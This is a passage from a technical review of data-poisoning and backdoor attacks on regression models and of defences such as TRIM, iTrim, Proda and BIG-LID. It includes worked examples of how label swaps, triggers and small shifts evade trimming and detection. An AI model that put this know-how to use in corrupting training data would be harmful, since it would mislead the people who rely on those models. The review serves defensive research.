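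In Li and colleagues' formula, the change in the chosen weight equals the residual of the attacker's point under the clean model, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the features. With the features fixed, the label determines the size and direction of the change. Li and colleagues also show that the attacker can replace the point with K copies, each shrunk by a factor of √K, and have exactly the same effect with less conspicuous values.

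An attacker who controls only labels can reach the same goal under least squares. In the ten-point example, raising the label at x = 1 by 4.58 and lowering the label at x = 10 by 4.58 cuts the slope from 1 to 0.5. The attacker can choose the best labels to change with the same ranking used for least-squares certificates.

An attacker who can change every label can set one weight exactly without changing the others. Suppose a model values each square metre of garden at $50. If the attacker subtracts $50 per square metre of garden from every recorded price, least squares gives garden size a weight of zero. The other weights and all the residuals stay the same, so no check of residuals can reveal the change. But the attacker has to alter the price of every house with a garden, and few attackers could do that.

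### False labels tied to a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called a trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and usually changes their labels to the desired output. These attacks alter features as well as labels, and the attacker must later be able to add the trigger to new inputs. The evidence cited here for regression comes from two student theses at Delft University of Technology.

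In the bachelor's thesis *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models*, Gulyás (2025) attacked a neural network that estimates three angles of a person's head from a photograph. The trigger was a gradual change in brightness across the image. Gulyás changed the labels of the altered images to (0, 0, 0), which means the person is facing straight ahead, and counted a prediction as forward-facing if all three angles were within 10 degrees of zero.

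The thesis also includes attacks that left the labels correct and added the trigger only to images of people who were already facing forward. The next table compares the two kinds of attack. Its last column gives the share of images of people not facing forward that the model classified correctly without the trigger but as forward-facing with it.

| Labels | Share of training images altered | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | Predictions turned to forward-facing |
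|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to (0, 0, 0) | 5% | Strong | Strong | 89.7% |
| Changed to (0, 0, 0) | 10% | Strong | Strong | 91.4% |
| True | 27% | Strong | Strong | 31.8% |
| True | 27% | Weak | Strong | 76.4% |

When training and testing used the same strong trigger, false labels were far more effective than true ones, even with far fewer altered images. False labels teach the network to associate the trigger directly with the output. But training with a weak trigger and testing with a strong one closed much of the gap, so an attack can succeed even when the labels are true.

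The effect on clean images is less clear. With false labels and the strong trigger, the average error on clean images stayed between 6.0 and 6.3 degrees, whether 5% or 50% of the training images had false labels. A model trained without any attack had an error of 2.74 degrees. However, Gulyás tested that model on images drawn at random from the same folders as its training data, and tested the attacked models on images from separate folders, which is probably a harder test. The difference between the two errors does not show how much the attack reduced accuracy.

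In the master's thesis *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression*, Simonov (2024) built triggers for linear regression from selected features. Choosing the features by their correlations caused larger errors than choosing them with a random forest. A linear model cannot learn a separate response to one pattern, so a trigger can change its prediction only through the weights of the features involved. Simonov also tested federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Those results depended heavily on how many participants were malicious.

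Research on label attacks against larger neural networks has concentrated on classification. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes an experiment in which deep networks fitted completely random labels with no training error, then failed on test data. Swapped regression labels would probably have a similar effect on a large network.

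## Tests of defences that trim and refit

A false label usually leaves a large residual if there are enough true labels to keep the fit accurate. An analyst can therefore fit a model, drop the examples with the largest residuals, and fit again. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, trace the idea to Legendre, who in 1805 advised rejecting equations whose errors looked too large. The method can fail because of masking, in which false labels pull the fit towards themselves and so have small residuals. The analyst also has to decide how many examples to drop.

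### TRIM step by step

Jagielski and colleagues designed a defence called TRIM for a training set of N examples, of which an attacker has injected p. That leaves n = N − p true examples. The analyst supplies p, and the algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose n of the N examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every example, including those left out.
3. Keep the n examples with the smallest residuals and fit the model to them.
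4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops falling.

An example that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next.

TRIM's loop always ends. Neither choosing the examples with the smallest residuals nor refitting the model can raise the loss, so the loss falls in every round until it stops changing. The loss cannot fall forever because there are only finitely many subsets of n examples. The proven upper bound on the number of rounds is the number of subsets, but in the experiments TRIM needed a few dozen rounds at most.

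Jagielski and colleagues also prove an error bound for the subset of n examples with the lowest possible loss. Let L be the loss of the clean model on the clean data, and let α = p/n. The best subset has a loss of at most L, because the n true examples are themselves one of the candidates. At least n − p of its members are true. Even if all the squared error falls on those, their MSE is at most

L · n/(n − p) = L/(1 − α).

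With 20 false examples for every 100 true ones, the MSE on these true examples is at most 1.25 times the clean loss.

The bound is weaker than it looks because TRIM may stop at a worse subset than the best one, and because the bound leaves out p of the true examples, which may be the ones the model now gets wrong. Trimming selects examples because the model fits them, so the clean examples it keeps may not resemble the clean data as a whole, although Jagielski and colleagues argue that any subset of the clean data does when α is small.

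Suppose 50 of 1,000 houses have a sea view, and an attacker adds a copy of each with a low price. If the false prices follow a linear pattern slightly more closely than the true ones, the 1,000 records that best fit a linear model exclude the true sea-view houses. The model then undervalues every house with a sea view, even though the bound still holds for the other 950 houses.

The same proof covers altered labels if n is the number of unaltered labels. L is then the loss of a model fitted only to the unaltered examples, which lack the highest and lowest labels after a percentile swap.

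### Hard thresholding and its guarantee

Three years before TRIM, Bhatia and colleagues analysed nearly the same loop, called TORRENT. It starts from a fit to all the data instead of a random subset, and in each round it keeps the fraction 1 − β of examples with the smallest residuals, a step called hard thresholding. The attacker in their analysis sees the features, the true labels and the noise, but can change only the labels.

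Their guarantee applies to the model that the loop actually reaches. If β is at least the share of false labels and there is no ordinary noise, the loop converges to the true weights whenever

(1 + √2) · Λ_β < λ_{1−β}.

Here Λ_β is the largest sum of squared feature values, in any direction, that a share β of the examples can have, and λ_{1−β} is the smallest such sum for a share 1 − β. With a single feature and no constant term, the condition requires the share β of examples farthest from zero to account for less than 29% of the total sum of squares. An attacker would pick those examples because they have the most leverage.

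For normally distributed features, Bhatia and colleagues prove that the condition holds when β is below 1/65, or about 1.5%. In a very large dataset with one such feature, it holds up to about 5.4%. Swapping the top and bottom 5% alters 10% of the labels, which is more than either limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the loop can still succeed when the condition does not hold.

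*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) applies the trim-and-refit loop to general models. In each round, the method keeps the examples with the smallest loss and continues training on them. *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (2017), a forerunner of TRIM, assumes that a few combinations of the features contain most of their information.

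### Trimming the ten points

In the ten-point example, trimming that starts from the full least-squares fit works after one swap. Dropping two examples removes both swapped labels, and refitting to the eight correctly labelled examples that remain gives the line y = x.

After two swaps, six of the ten labels are still true, but masking causes trimming to drop the true points at x = 3, 4, 7 and 8 instead. The remaining six points are the four with false labels and the true ones at x = 5 and 6, and the line fitted to them has a slope of −0.985. The four dropped points also have the largest residuals under this line, so the loop stops. The MSE on the true labels is 32.5, compared with 20.5 for least squares without trimming.

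The starting subset can decide the outcome. If TRIM starts with x = 2 to 7, which includes one false label, it finds the true line after one round. If it starts with x = 1 and x = 3 to 7, it ends at −0.985. An analyst can run TRIM from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest training error, which here is 0 for the true line and 0.33 for the false one. Suggala and colleagues also use randomness to escape such wrong solutions, but they prove success only against attackers who choose their changes without seeing the data.

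Two swaps make 40% of the labels false. Trimming works much better against a percentile swap at lower rates. The following figures are calculated for very large datasets with jointly normal features and labels, where the features explain 80% of the label variance. After a 5% swap at each end, the least-squares fit is nearly flat, so the most extreme labels, which are the swapped ones, have the largest residuals. Dropping 10% of the examples removes almost all of the swapped labels in the first round.

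| Share swapped at each end | Least squares | Least absolute deviations | Trimming the correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 10% | −0.30 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

Each number is the fraction of the true slope that remains. Trimming cannot restore the true labels that the swap erased, and the analyst must choose the right share of examples to drop. If the analyst drops only 5% after the 5% swap, half the false labels stay in and the slope settles at just over half its true value.

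### The 2018 comparison

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on ridge regression and LASSO against their strongest attacks, which inject points with optimised features. They compared it with three older methods:

- Huber regression, which limits the pull of large residuals.
- RANSAC, which fits a model to a small random sample, counts the examples that lie far from it, and tries another sample if there are too many.
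- RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", which trains with and without an example and discards it if including it makes predictions on a validation sample much worse.

The table gives the results for house prices. The errors are for ridge regression, as multiples of the clean model's test MSE.

| Defence | MSE relative to the clean model | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – |
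| Huber regression | 198 | 7.86 seconds |
| RONI | 71 | 15.69 seconds |
| RANSAC | 4.7 | 0.33 seconds |
| TRIM | Within 1% of 1 | 0.02 seconds |

"Manipulating Machine Learning: Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures for Regression Learning" reports that TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the clean model's on all three datasets, except for a LASSO model of house prices, where its MSE was 6.4% lower. In the most extreme comparison, Huber regression had 1,295 times the error of TRIM.

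The experimenters gave TRIM the exact number of false points, which a real analyst would not know. They also used that number to decide when RANSAC should accept a model. RONI suits attacks in which single examples do visible harm, such as one spam message containing a whole dictionary. When many false examples each do a little harm, removing one hardly changes the validation error. The validation sample also had only 50 examples, and some of those could be false.

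### Why Huber regression failed in one study and not in another

Two years later, Müller and colleagues found that Flip barely affected Huber regression. With 2% false examples in the warfarin data, its mean absolute error rose from 8.40 to 8.46, while ridge regression's rose from 8.49 to 10.99.

The better explanation for the earlier failure is still that the 2018 attack chose features as well as labels, so it could give its false points high leverage. Each feature had to stay between 0 and 1, but a house had 275 of them, many of which were yes-or-no codes for categories. The attack could put a false house in several categories at once, which would place it far from any real house. Jagielski and colleagues instead attribute the failure to false points that resemble real ones, but this is unlikely to be the reason, because Flip's points differ from real examples only in their labels.

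A test on the ten clean points can vary only the features of the injected points. The first version adds two false points, one at x = 1 with label 10 and one at x = 10 with label 1. The second version keeps the same false labels but places the two points ten times as far from the average x, at −39.5 and 50.5.

| Position of the two false points | Slope under least squares | Slope under Huber regression, T = 2 |
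|---|---|---|
| x = 1 and x = 10 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| x = −39.5 and x = 50.5 | −0.08 | −0.09 |

Huber regression keeps most of the true slope of 1 when the features are ordinary, but it does no better than least squares when they are extreme, because its loss limits the influence of residuals but not of features.

Extreme features are therefore enough to produce the conflict, but other differences between the studies may have contributed. The 2018 tests went up to a poisoning rate of 20%, and those of Müller and colleagues up to 10%. For Huber regression, Jagielski and colleagues report tuning only the threshold, whereas they tuned the penalties of the ridge and LASSO models by cross-validation. A weakly penalised model is unstable with 275 features and about 467 training examples, which could explain why Huber regression did worse than an undefended ridge model. Running Huber regression against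 both attacks on the same data, with the same penalty, would separate these causes.

### Guessing the poisoning rate

Müller and colleagues object that TRIM requires an analyst to guess how many examples are false, without knowing whether any are. They added 4% false examples to three datasets with Flip and ran TRIM with guesses from 0 to 10%. The test error was lowest at the correct guess. Lower guesses left false examples in the data, and higher ones removed true examples that the model needed. Cross-validation cannot identify the correct guess, because the held-out data may contain false labels too.

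iTrim tracks how the training error falls as the guessed share of false examples rises. While false examples remain, trimming more of them cuts the error sharply. Once they are gone, further trimming removes true examples and the error falls slowly. On the warfarin data with 4% false examples, the training error dropped to almost zero at the correct guess and then levelled off.

The algorithm runs TRIM at several evenly spaced rates and records the training error for each. It then picks the lowest rate whose error differs from the previous rate's by less than a threshold t. Müller and colleagues scaled the labels to between 0 and 1 and set t = 0.001. They tried six rates, from 0 to 14% in steps of 2.8 percentage points.

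iTrim removed nearly all of the damage to the warfarin models. With 2% false examples, the median error across seven models had risen by 29%. After iTrim, each model's error was between 0.98 and 1.03 times its clean value. The number of patients with an acceptable dose, meaning within 20% of the correct one, had fallen by a median of 21% and returned to its clean level. Huber regression without any cleaning did just as well here, with an error of 8.46 against 8.51 for ridge regression after iTrim.

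On 26 datasets, iTrim did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14% for the poisoning rate. The gap was widest when the true rate was far below 14% and narrowed as the rate approached 14%. Cleaning one dataset took 1.6 minutes on average, using about six processor cores.

### When the training error has no clear bend

Flip moves labels as far as the permitted range allows, so it produces an unusually sharp bend. Smaller changes may not produce a bend that iTrim can detect. Each step between the six rates removes at most 2.7% of the examples. If the residuals of those examples are below 0.19, removing them lowers the MSE by less than 0.027 × 0.19², or about 0.001. An attacker can therefore stay below the threshold by keeping each false label's distance from the fitted line under 19% of the label range, and iTrim then stops at 2.8% however many labels are false.

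Noisy labels cause the opposite mistake, because trimming lowers the training error even in clean data with normally distributed residuals. The next table shows what iTrim would do with clean data at three noise levels, assuming a very large dataset and a correct linear model.

| MSE of the clean model | Fall in training error at the first step | Rate that iTrim selects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0005 | 2.8% |
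| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 5.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.0032 | 14% |

The first row matches the typical clean error in Müller and colleagues' experiments, which helps explain why their threshold worked. An MSE of 0.02 corresponds to a typical error of 14% of the label range, and iTrim would then discard about an eighth of a clean dataset. Scaling the threshold to the noise would help, but the analyst would need a noise estimate that false labels have not inflated.

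Müller and colleagues report that thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 performed comparably. At the six rates they used, however, a threshold of 0.05 would make iTrim stop at the first comparison on every dataset, because removing 2.7% of the examples cannot lower the MSE by more than 0.027 if no residual exceeds 1. The rule also overshoots by one step, because it detects the bend only when the error has stopped falling. For the same reason, it never selects a rate of zero, even on clean data.

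None of these experiments tested a percentile swap. Such a swap should produce a clear bend when the features predict the labels well, because the swapped labels then lie far from the model's predictions. When the features explain little of the variation in the labels, a swapped label may lie no farther from its prediction than many true labels do, and the bend fades.

### Fits to many small samples

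Proda, a defence by Wen and colleagues, relies on the chance that a small random sample contains no false examples. If the poisoning rate is α, a sample of γ examples is clean with probability of about (1 − α)^γ. The analyst draws enough samples, β of them, to make it very unlikely that all contain a false example:

(1 − (1 − α)^γ)^β < 0.00001.

Proda fits a model to each sample, finds the n examples closest to that model, refits to those, and keeps the set with the lowest MSE.

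This solves the ten-point example after two swaps. With α = 40% and γ = 2, the formula gives 26 random pairs. Any pair of true points gives the line y = x, and the six points closest to that line are the six true ones. Their MSE is zero, which is lower than that of any alternative.

The number of samples Proda must draw grows quickly with the number of features, because the size of each sample, γ, must exceed the number of features. At a poisoning rate of 20%, Proda must draw 38 samples if each has 6 examples, and about 807,000 if each has 50. Using all 275 features of the house-price data would require more than 10²⁷ samples. Wen and colleagues used only the first three to eight features of each dataset in their tests. At a poisoning rate of 2%, about 3,000 samples would be enough for all 275 features, so Proda is most practical against small attacks.

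They emphasise that TRIM could in theory take exponentially long, while the number of samples limits Proda's running time. By their estimates, however, TRIM takes 0.021 seconds on average and Proda takes 807 seconds with samples of 50. They calculated these times from iteration counts rather than measuring them. The stated speed of 1,000 iterations per microsecond must be a misprint, because the times match 1,000 per second.

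The accuracy results are hard to use because Wen and colleagues measured the error on the training examples that Proda retained. Dropping the worst-fitting examples lowers this error whether they are false or true. On house prices, with 4% of examples false and an assumed rate of 20%, the error was 0.002, against 0.03 for the clean data. Their advice to assume a higher rate than any realistic one therefore lacks support, and it conflicts with what Müller and colleagues found, which is that overestimating the rate raises the error on test data. Underestimating the rate raised the error even on the retained examples, to 0.075 on house prices when the true rate was 20% and the assumed rate was 10%.

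### Curved models and reduced weights

The 1% result for TRIM comes from linear models. In *Closing the BIG-LID* (2021), Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues tested defences on nonlinear regression with three datasets. Their attack made false examples by copying real ones and changing their features as well as their labels by limited amounts. With 10% false examples and no defence, test MSE rose by 7% on appliance data, 24% on house prices and 29% on heart disease data.

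TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression gave higher errors than using no defence in most of these tests. Weerasinghe and colleagues believe that TRIM failed because it removed true examples. A curved model depends more on the few examples in each region, so removing them can increase the error more than keeping a false example whose label has changed only slightly.

Their own defence, BIG-LID, lowers the weight of suspicious examples instead of deleting them. In each round it goes through these steps:

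1. Find the training examples to which the error on a validation set is most sensitive.
2. Measure how isolated each of them is, using LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ/r_max)], where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th of its k nearest neighbours and r_max is the largest of those distances.
3. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the logarithms of these values, and treat the examples that probably belong to the higher curve as suspects.
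4. Refit the model with a low weight on every suspect so far.

At the end, the defence returns the model with the lowest validation error. With 6% false examples, it kept the rise in MSE below 5% on the house price and appliance datasets. When Weerasinghe and colleagues deleted the suspected examples instead, the error rose overall.

BIG-LID may be less effective when an attacker changes only the labels. The distances in step 2 depend on all the features as well as the label, so with dozens of features, one false label barely changes them. False labels in the validation set could also lead the method to pick the wrong model.

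### True labels that look false

Trimming does little harm on clean data if the model is correct and the noise is symmetric. The residuals are then unrelated to the features, so dropping the largest ones leaves the slopes unbiased but less precise. However, trimming makes the model look better than it is. If the residuals are normally distributed, removing the 10% of examples with the largest residuals cuts the training MSE to 62% of its true value.

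Rare but correct labels that the model fits poorly are a bigger problem. Suppose the labels at x = 1 to 9 equal x, and the true label at x = 10 is 20, as it might be for the one luxury house in a sample. Least squares predicts 13.5 at x = 10. Trimming one example removes that point, and the refitted model predicts 10 there, half the true value. The other nine predictions become exact, so the average error can fall while the error on the unusual case grows.

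An attacker who raised a true label of 10 to 20 would produce the same ten numbers, and trimming would then be correct. No rule based on residuals can distinguish the two situations. An analyst can, however, look at which examples the algorithm dropped. If most are expensive houses or patients on high doses, the analyst can check their labels against the original records, which takes far less work than checking the whole dataset, and return the correctly labelled examples to the training data.

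## Methods for finding the changed labels

Trimming deletes the examples that fit worst, whereas a detector ranks every example by how suspicious its label looks, so an analyst can check the top-ranked ones against the original records. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that a detector only has to put the labels in the right order, not estimate the probability of each one. They add that "mislabelled" is hard to define when several labels are possible for the same features, because a rare true label is also improbable. Some of the unlikely labels that a ranking finds are therefore true.

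### Scoring a ranked list

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are false. Recall is the share of all false labels that a detector flags. If a detector flags 90% of the false labels and 5% of the true ones in a dataset of 10,000 examples, its recall is 90%, but its precision depends on how many of the 10,000 labels are false.

| Share of labels altered | False labels flagged | True labels flagged | Precision |
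|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Precision falls because there are fewer false labels to find, while the number of false alarms hardly changes.

An analyst who can check only a fixed number of records needs to know the recall, which is the share of all false labels found among those records. If 100 of 10,000 labels are false, checking 200 records at random finds two false labels on average. A ranking that puts 80 of the false labels in the top 200 has a recall of 80% and a precision of 40%. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) check as many records as there are false labels, which makes precision and recall equal. Their benchmark covers only classification, and in practice an analyst would not know the number of false labels.

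Two other scores summarise the whole ranking:

- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen false label ranks above a randomly chosen true one. Random ranking scores 0.5.
- **AUPRC** is roughly the average precision as the analyst moves down the list from one false label to the next. Random ranking scores about the same as the poisoning rate.

AUPRC is more informative than AUROC when few labels are false, because a method with a high AUROC can still put many false alarms at the top of the list.

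### Errors on examples the model has not seen

The simplest score is the held-out residual, |yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|, where f₋ᵢ is a model fitted without example i. To save time, analysts usually split the data into five or ten parts and score each part with a model fitted on the others. Even a fully grown tree, which reproduces its training labels exactly, has useful held-out residuals.

In the ten-point example, an analyst who checks the two records with the largest held-out residuals finds both false labels after one swap. After two swaps, the correctly labeled points at x = 3 and x = 8 have the largest residuals because of masking, so the same check finds no false labels.

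In a large dataset, detection depends just as sharply on the size of the swap. Suppose features and labels are jointly normal, the model is fit by least squares, and the features explain 80% of the label variance. After a swap of 5% at each end, the 10% of examples with the largest residuals include nearly all of the swapped labels. After a swap of 10% at each end, the slopes have changed sign, and the 20% of examples with the largest residuals include just under half of the swapped labels.

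Small changes are hard to find even if the model is perfect. Suppose the ordinary errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker shifts a label by a. The false label has a larger residual than a random true one with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

where p is the probability that a standard normal value falls below a/√2. This gives an AUROC of 0.64 for a shift of 1, 0.86 for a shift of 2 and 0.97 for a shift of 3.

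Pickler and colleagues found that held-out scoring did not consistently improve detection in classification. The most reliable method in their tests averaged a network's predictions for its own training examples over all rounds of training. Networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise false labels, so their early predictions still differ from those labels. The same idea could work for regression networks, but the benchmark did not test it.

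### Dividing by the expected error

A large residual need not mean a false label. Zhou, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model*, give two other causes: the model may have seen few similar examples, or labels may vary widely among examples with the same features. They estimate both kinds of uncertainty and divide the held-out residual by their sum or by their geometric mean:

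- û(x) is the standard deviation of the predictions at x from many models, each fitted to a random resample of the data.
- σ̂(x) is the typical size of the residual at x, which a second model predicts from the features.

In an artificial dataset where both uncertainties varied, Zhou and colleagues shifted 10% of the labels by 2. They found 19 of the 27 false labels when they divided the residual by the sum of the two uncertainties, and 6 when they used the residual alone.

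Division can make false labels harder to find if an attacker concentrates the changes in one region. Leaving out û, suppose 30% of the labels in a region are 10 units too high, and the model predicts the local average. Its predictions there are 3 units too high, so the false labels have residuals of about 7 and the true ones about 3. The average residual is 4.2, and dividing by it gives each false label a score of about 1.7. In the rest of the data, if the errors are normal, about 18% of true labels have residuals more than 1.7 times their local average. These true labels rank above the false ones, even if their residuals are smaller in absolute terms.

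Zhou and colleagues also tested the scores on five datasets that had both recorded labels and more accurate ones. Most of the errors occurred naturally, and none came from an attacker. The table gives the AUPRC with gradient-boosted trees, after a filtering step.

| Label | Share of labels wrong | Residual | Residual divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide from a cheap sensor | 5.1% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
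| Novelty of metaphors, rated by crowd workers | 6.6% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Politeness of Stack Exchange requests | 11.9% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Politeness of Wikipedia requests | 23.0% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Telomere measurements (simulated) | 4.7% | 0.78 | 0.83 |

For the first two datasets, both scores are little better than random ranking. The sensor was prone to drift, which pushes many readings in the same direction, so a model trained on those readings may learn the drift. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method will not outperform plain residuals when errors are systematically biased. They add that no statistical procedure can detect such errors. That is true if the false labels are consistent with everything else in the data, but a small percentile swap leaves many true labels that contradict the false ones.

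One of the other scores compared on the same datasets ranked labels by how rare their values were, without using the features. It had an average AUPRC of 0.19, against 0.42 for the residual, and its 100 most suspicious labels contained fewer errors than 100 random ones would. A percentile swap doesn't change the label histogram, so this score would flag extreme labels whether or not anyone had swapped them. Another score, the residual divided by the size of the label, averaged 0.36. It gives the two labels in a swap different scores. If an attacker exchanges the labels 10 and 100 and the model still predicts the true values, the relative error is 9 for the label changed to 10 and 0.9 for the label changed to 100.

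### How much to filter

False labels also distort the model and its uncertainty estimates, so Zhou and colleagues remove the most suspicious examples and refit. Their procedure chooses how many to remove:

1. Score every example with held-out predictions.
2. Remove the worst 1% and refit, then do the same for the worst 2%, and so on up to a limit.
3. For each fit, measure the share of label variance explained, R², over the entire dataset, including the removed examples.
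4. Keep the fit with the highest R².

Measuring R² on the remaining examples alone would not work, because it rises whenever the worst-fitting examples go.

In simulations with 200 examples, 10% of them shifted by a constant, the procedure removed close to 10% on average, but often not the examples with false labels. With a shift of −1 on the curved data, the procedure removed 11.3% of the examples when it used the plain residual. About 85% of the removed labels were true, so the share of false labels fell only from 10% to 9.4%. With a shift of −3, filtering raised the AUPRC of the plain residual from 0.60 to 0.66 on the curved data, and from 0.84 to 0.94 on data with a linear relationship.

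A percentile swap can make the selection rule reject the correct repair. Least squares fitted to all the data, including the false labels, already gives the highest possible R² on that data. In the earlier case of a 5% swap at each end, with features that explain 80% of the variance, the poisoned model has an R² of 0.01 on the recorded labels. Removing exactly the swapped labels restores 89% of the true slope, but R² on the recorded labels falls to −0.46 because the better model's predictions are far from the false labels. The same problem affects any model that minimises squared error and has plenty of data. With little data, a flexible model can overfit the false labels, and removing them may then raise R².

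### A noise level for every label

A Gaussian process predicts the label of a new example from the labels of similar examples, using a similarity function that the analyst chooses. It also gives each prediction a standard deviation. It normally assumes that all labels are equally noisy. Tang, Zhu and de Jong (2021), in *Detecting Label Noise via Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, instead give each label its own noise variance vᵢ, look for the variances that make the observed labels most probable, and treat labels with large variances as suspect.

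Let K be the matrix of similarities and C = K + diag(v). The held-out error and its variance have exact formulas, so there is no need to refit the model for each example:

error = (C⁻¹y)ᵢ / (C⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, variance = 1 / (C⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

Each round multiplies vᵢ, the noise level of label i, by the squared error divided by the variance. The noise level goes up if the model's error on that label is larger than predicted, and otherwise goes down. Tang and colleagues found that these updates converged in nearly all their tests, but they proved convergence only for a special case.

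They tested the method on properties of small organic molecules from the QM7 and QM9 datasets, adding independent normal noise to between 10% and 90% of the labels. The table gives results for when 10% of the labels were noisy and the noise had half the standard deviation of the clean labels.

| Property | AUROC | Precision at 70% recall | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomisation energy (QM7) | 0.991 | 97% | 80% |
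| Polarisability | 0.858 | 45% | 17% |
| Band gap | 0.728 | 19% | 11% |

The model predicts the energies very accurately from clean data, but not the band gaps. For band gaps, finding 95% of the noisy labels is barely more efficient than checking records at random.

On the energy data, the AUROC was still 0.961 with noise in 90% of the labels. Using separate noise levels instead of one shared level also reduced the harm to the model. With noise in 10% of the labels, the average error fell from 4.93 to 1.12 kilocalories per mole, compared with 1.05 on clean data.

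The method tolerates this much corruption because the noise is independent and averages to zero, so the labels of similar molecules still average to the right value. The errors from a percentile swap don't have these properties. With a straight-line model and equal starting noise levels, the updates find the true line through the ten points when one pair of labels has been swapped. When two pairs have been swapped, the updates settle on y = 11 − x, which passes through the four false labels, and assign all the noise to the six true ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that an attacker would do the most damage with many small changes that stay within the model's expected error.

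### Comparing neighbours

A neighbour-based detector compares each label with those of the most similar examples. A simple score is the distance between a label and the median label of its k nearest neighbours. With k = 4, this score identifies the false labels in the ten-point example even after two swaps. The swapped labels score 5.5 and 4.5, and the highest score for a true label is 4.0. Each score depends only on nearby labels, so false labels at opposite ends of the data can't combine to distort it, as they can when they tilt a fitted line. The method fails if the attacker changes most of the labels in a neighbourhood, because the median is then false too.

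N-LID, a different neighbour method, looks at how examples are spaced. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, start from local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the measure of isolation used in the later BIG-LID defence. They divide the average LID of an example's neighbours by its own:

N-LID(x) = [(1/k) Σ LID(xᵢ)] / LID(x).

A high value means that the example's surroundings differ from those of its neighbours. The defence scales each value to a number v between 0 and 1 and gives the example the weight 1 − √(2v − v²) when fitting the model. Even an example with v = 0.1 loses 44% of its weight, so the method greatly reduces the influence of many correctly labelled examples to suppress the false ones.

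The tests used the injection attack of Jagielski and colleagues, which changes features as well as labels. They covered poisoning rates up to 20% and both of the attack's starting labels, 1 − y and its rounded value. With rounded labels, N-LID reduced the average test MSE of ridge regression by 67% on house prices and 12% on loans, and had almost no effect on simulated radio data. These figures measure the model's error, so they do not show how many false examples N-LID found. The reported 25.6% rise in MSE from the attack on house prices is hard to reconcile with a 67% reduction, and is probably a multiple misprinted as a percentage.

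This test is the closest of these to a swap of extremes because it starts from inverted labels, but N-LID relies on the attacker having moved the features. If the distances use only features, changing labels doesn't change any N-LID value. Including the label in the distances helps little when there are many features. For example, two houses that differ in ten categories, each coded as a set of yes-or-no features, are √20 ≈ 4.47 apart. Changing one label across its whole range, from 0 to 1, can increase that distance to at most √21 ≈ 4.58.

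Weerasinghe and colleagues also found a flaw in the 2018 tests of TRIM. The published code placed the false examples after the clean ones and began by fitting the first n rows, which were exactly the clean data. The researchers shuffled the rows and tested TRIM again. With rounded labels, it reduced the MSE on house prices by 38%, less than N-LID did, and raised the MSE on the radio data by 32%. With unrounded labels, it reduced the MSE on house prices by 70%. TRIM's near-perfect results in 2018 may therefore be largely due to its starting point.

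### Influence on the model

A label can have a large residual without affecting the model much. Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed in 1977, measures how far all the predictions of a least-squares model move when one example is left out:

Dᵢ = rᵢ²hᵢᵢ / [p s²(1 − hᵢᵢ)²].

Here rᵢ is the residual, hᵢᵢ the leverage, p the number of coefficients and s² the estimated variance of the errors. After one swap in the ten-point example, the swapped labels have a Cook's distance of 0.82, and the highest value for a true label is 0.25. After two swaps, the true points at x = 3 and x = 8 have the highest distance, 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the swapped labels at the ends. Cook's distance removes one example at a time, so it also fails under masking.

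Studentized residuals, which divide each residual by its standard error, have the same weakness. Simonov used them to look for backdoor examples in linear regression, where the attacker had changed both features and labels. The results varied and got worse as the poisoning rate rose.

Influence is far more useful if the analyst has even one label known to be correct. Leaving out example i changes the least-squares prediction at another point j by

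−hⱼᵢ rᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ).

Suppose that after two swaps the analyst measures a new example at x = 10 and finds that its label is 10, but the model predicts only 2.9. The analyst can then rank the training labels by how much removing each one would raise this prediction. With this one trusted label, the four swapped labels rank highest. Removing those at x = 10, 9, 1 and 2 raises the prediction by 1.01, 0.57, 0.42 and 0.18 respectively, while removing any true label raises it by at most 0.06.

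If the label used for checking is itself false, true labels rank as suspicious. For example, if the analyst uses a record at x = 10 with a false label of 1, the most suspicious example is the correctly labeled one at x = 8, whose removal would lower the prediction by 1.13.

For models without an exact formula, influence functions estimate the effect without refitting. The change in the validation error V when example i is left out is approximately

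(1/n) ∇Vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where ∇V and ∇ℓᵢ are the gradients of the validation error and of the example's own loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means that removing the example would improve the predictions. Weerasinghe and colleagues use influence of this kind in the first step of BIG-LID. The approximation is less reliable for large changes and for networks whose training loss has many minima.

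### Patterned changes and trusted labels

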